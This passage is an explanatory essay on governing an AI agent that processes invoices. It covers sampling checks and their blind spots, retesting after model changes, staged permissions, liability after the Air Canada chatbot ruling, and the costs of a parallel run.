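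The monthly check of 30 invoices is good at detecting a sudden collapse but poor at detecting a slow decline. If the error rate rose to 5%, the sample would have a 79% chance of including at least one error in the first month. If it rose to 1%, the chance would be only 26%. The company could check more invoices, but that would reduce the saving.

The analyst retests the agent after any change to its model, harness, instructions, tools or effort setting. She runs the old and new versions on the 60 awkward cases and 100 new random ones, and looks at every case on which they differ. If the new version corrects six minor errors but pays one duplicate that the old version caught, it does not get the old version's permissions, even though its average has improved. The old version keeps working in the meantime. If the supplier has withdrawn it, the new one starts in drafting. Princeton University's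 response also recommends retesting at regular intervals, which could reveal a change that the supplier didn't announce.

### What the procedure cannot settle

The procedure estimates how large the losses might be but doesn't determine who should bear them. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information that its chatbot had given a customer. Princeton University's response cites the case as establishing that organisations are legally responsible for what their agents produce, though one Canadian tribunal's ruling does not bind courts elsewhere. The ruling also doesn't determine how an airline and its chatbot's supplier would divide the cost. The finance manager's company needs to settle that division in its contract with its own supplier. It should also decide whether she is personally to blame for approving a wrong payment, because if this is unclear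 she might reject so many payments that the agent saves nothing.

Running the agent alongside staff for two months would also cost the company £2,400 in lost savings, since the agent should save £2 an invoice, or £1,200 a month, after allowing for errors. One severe error would cost £20,000, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of one by more than 12 percentage points, and it may also prevent smaller losses. Nobody can calculate how much the delay would lower that chance from 1,500 invoices without a severe error, so the manager has to judge it. The delay also affects suppliers if overworked staff currently pay them late, because the late payments would continue for two more months.

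The £1 allowance for errors is also a choice. A company with plenty of cash might accept more losses in return for a faster start. If a single £20,000 loss could close a company, it would be right to keep the agent at drafting even if the agent passed every test. The list of errors includes only those the manager and the analyst thought of. If the agent emails a supplier's confidential prices to a competitor, for example, the company will have no limit for that error and no test cases like it.
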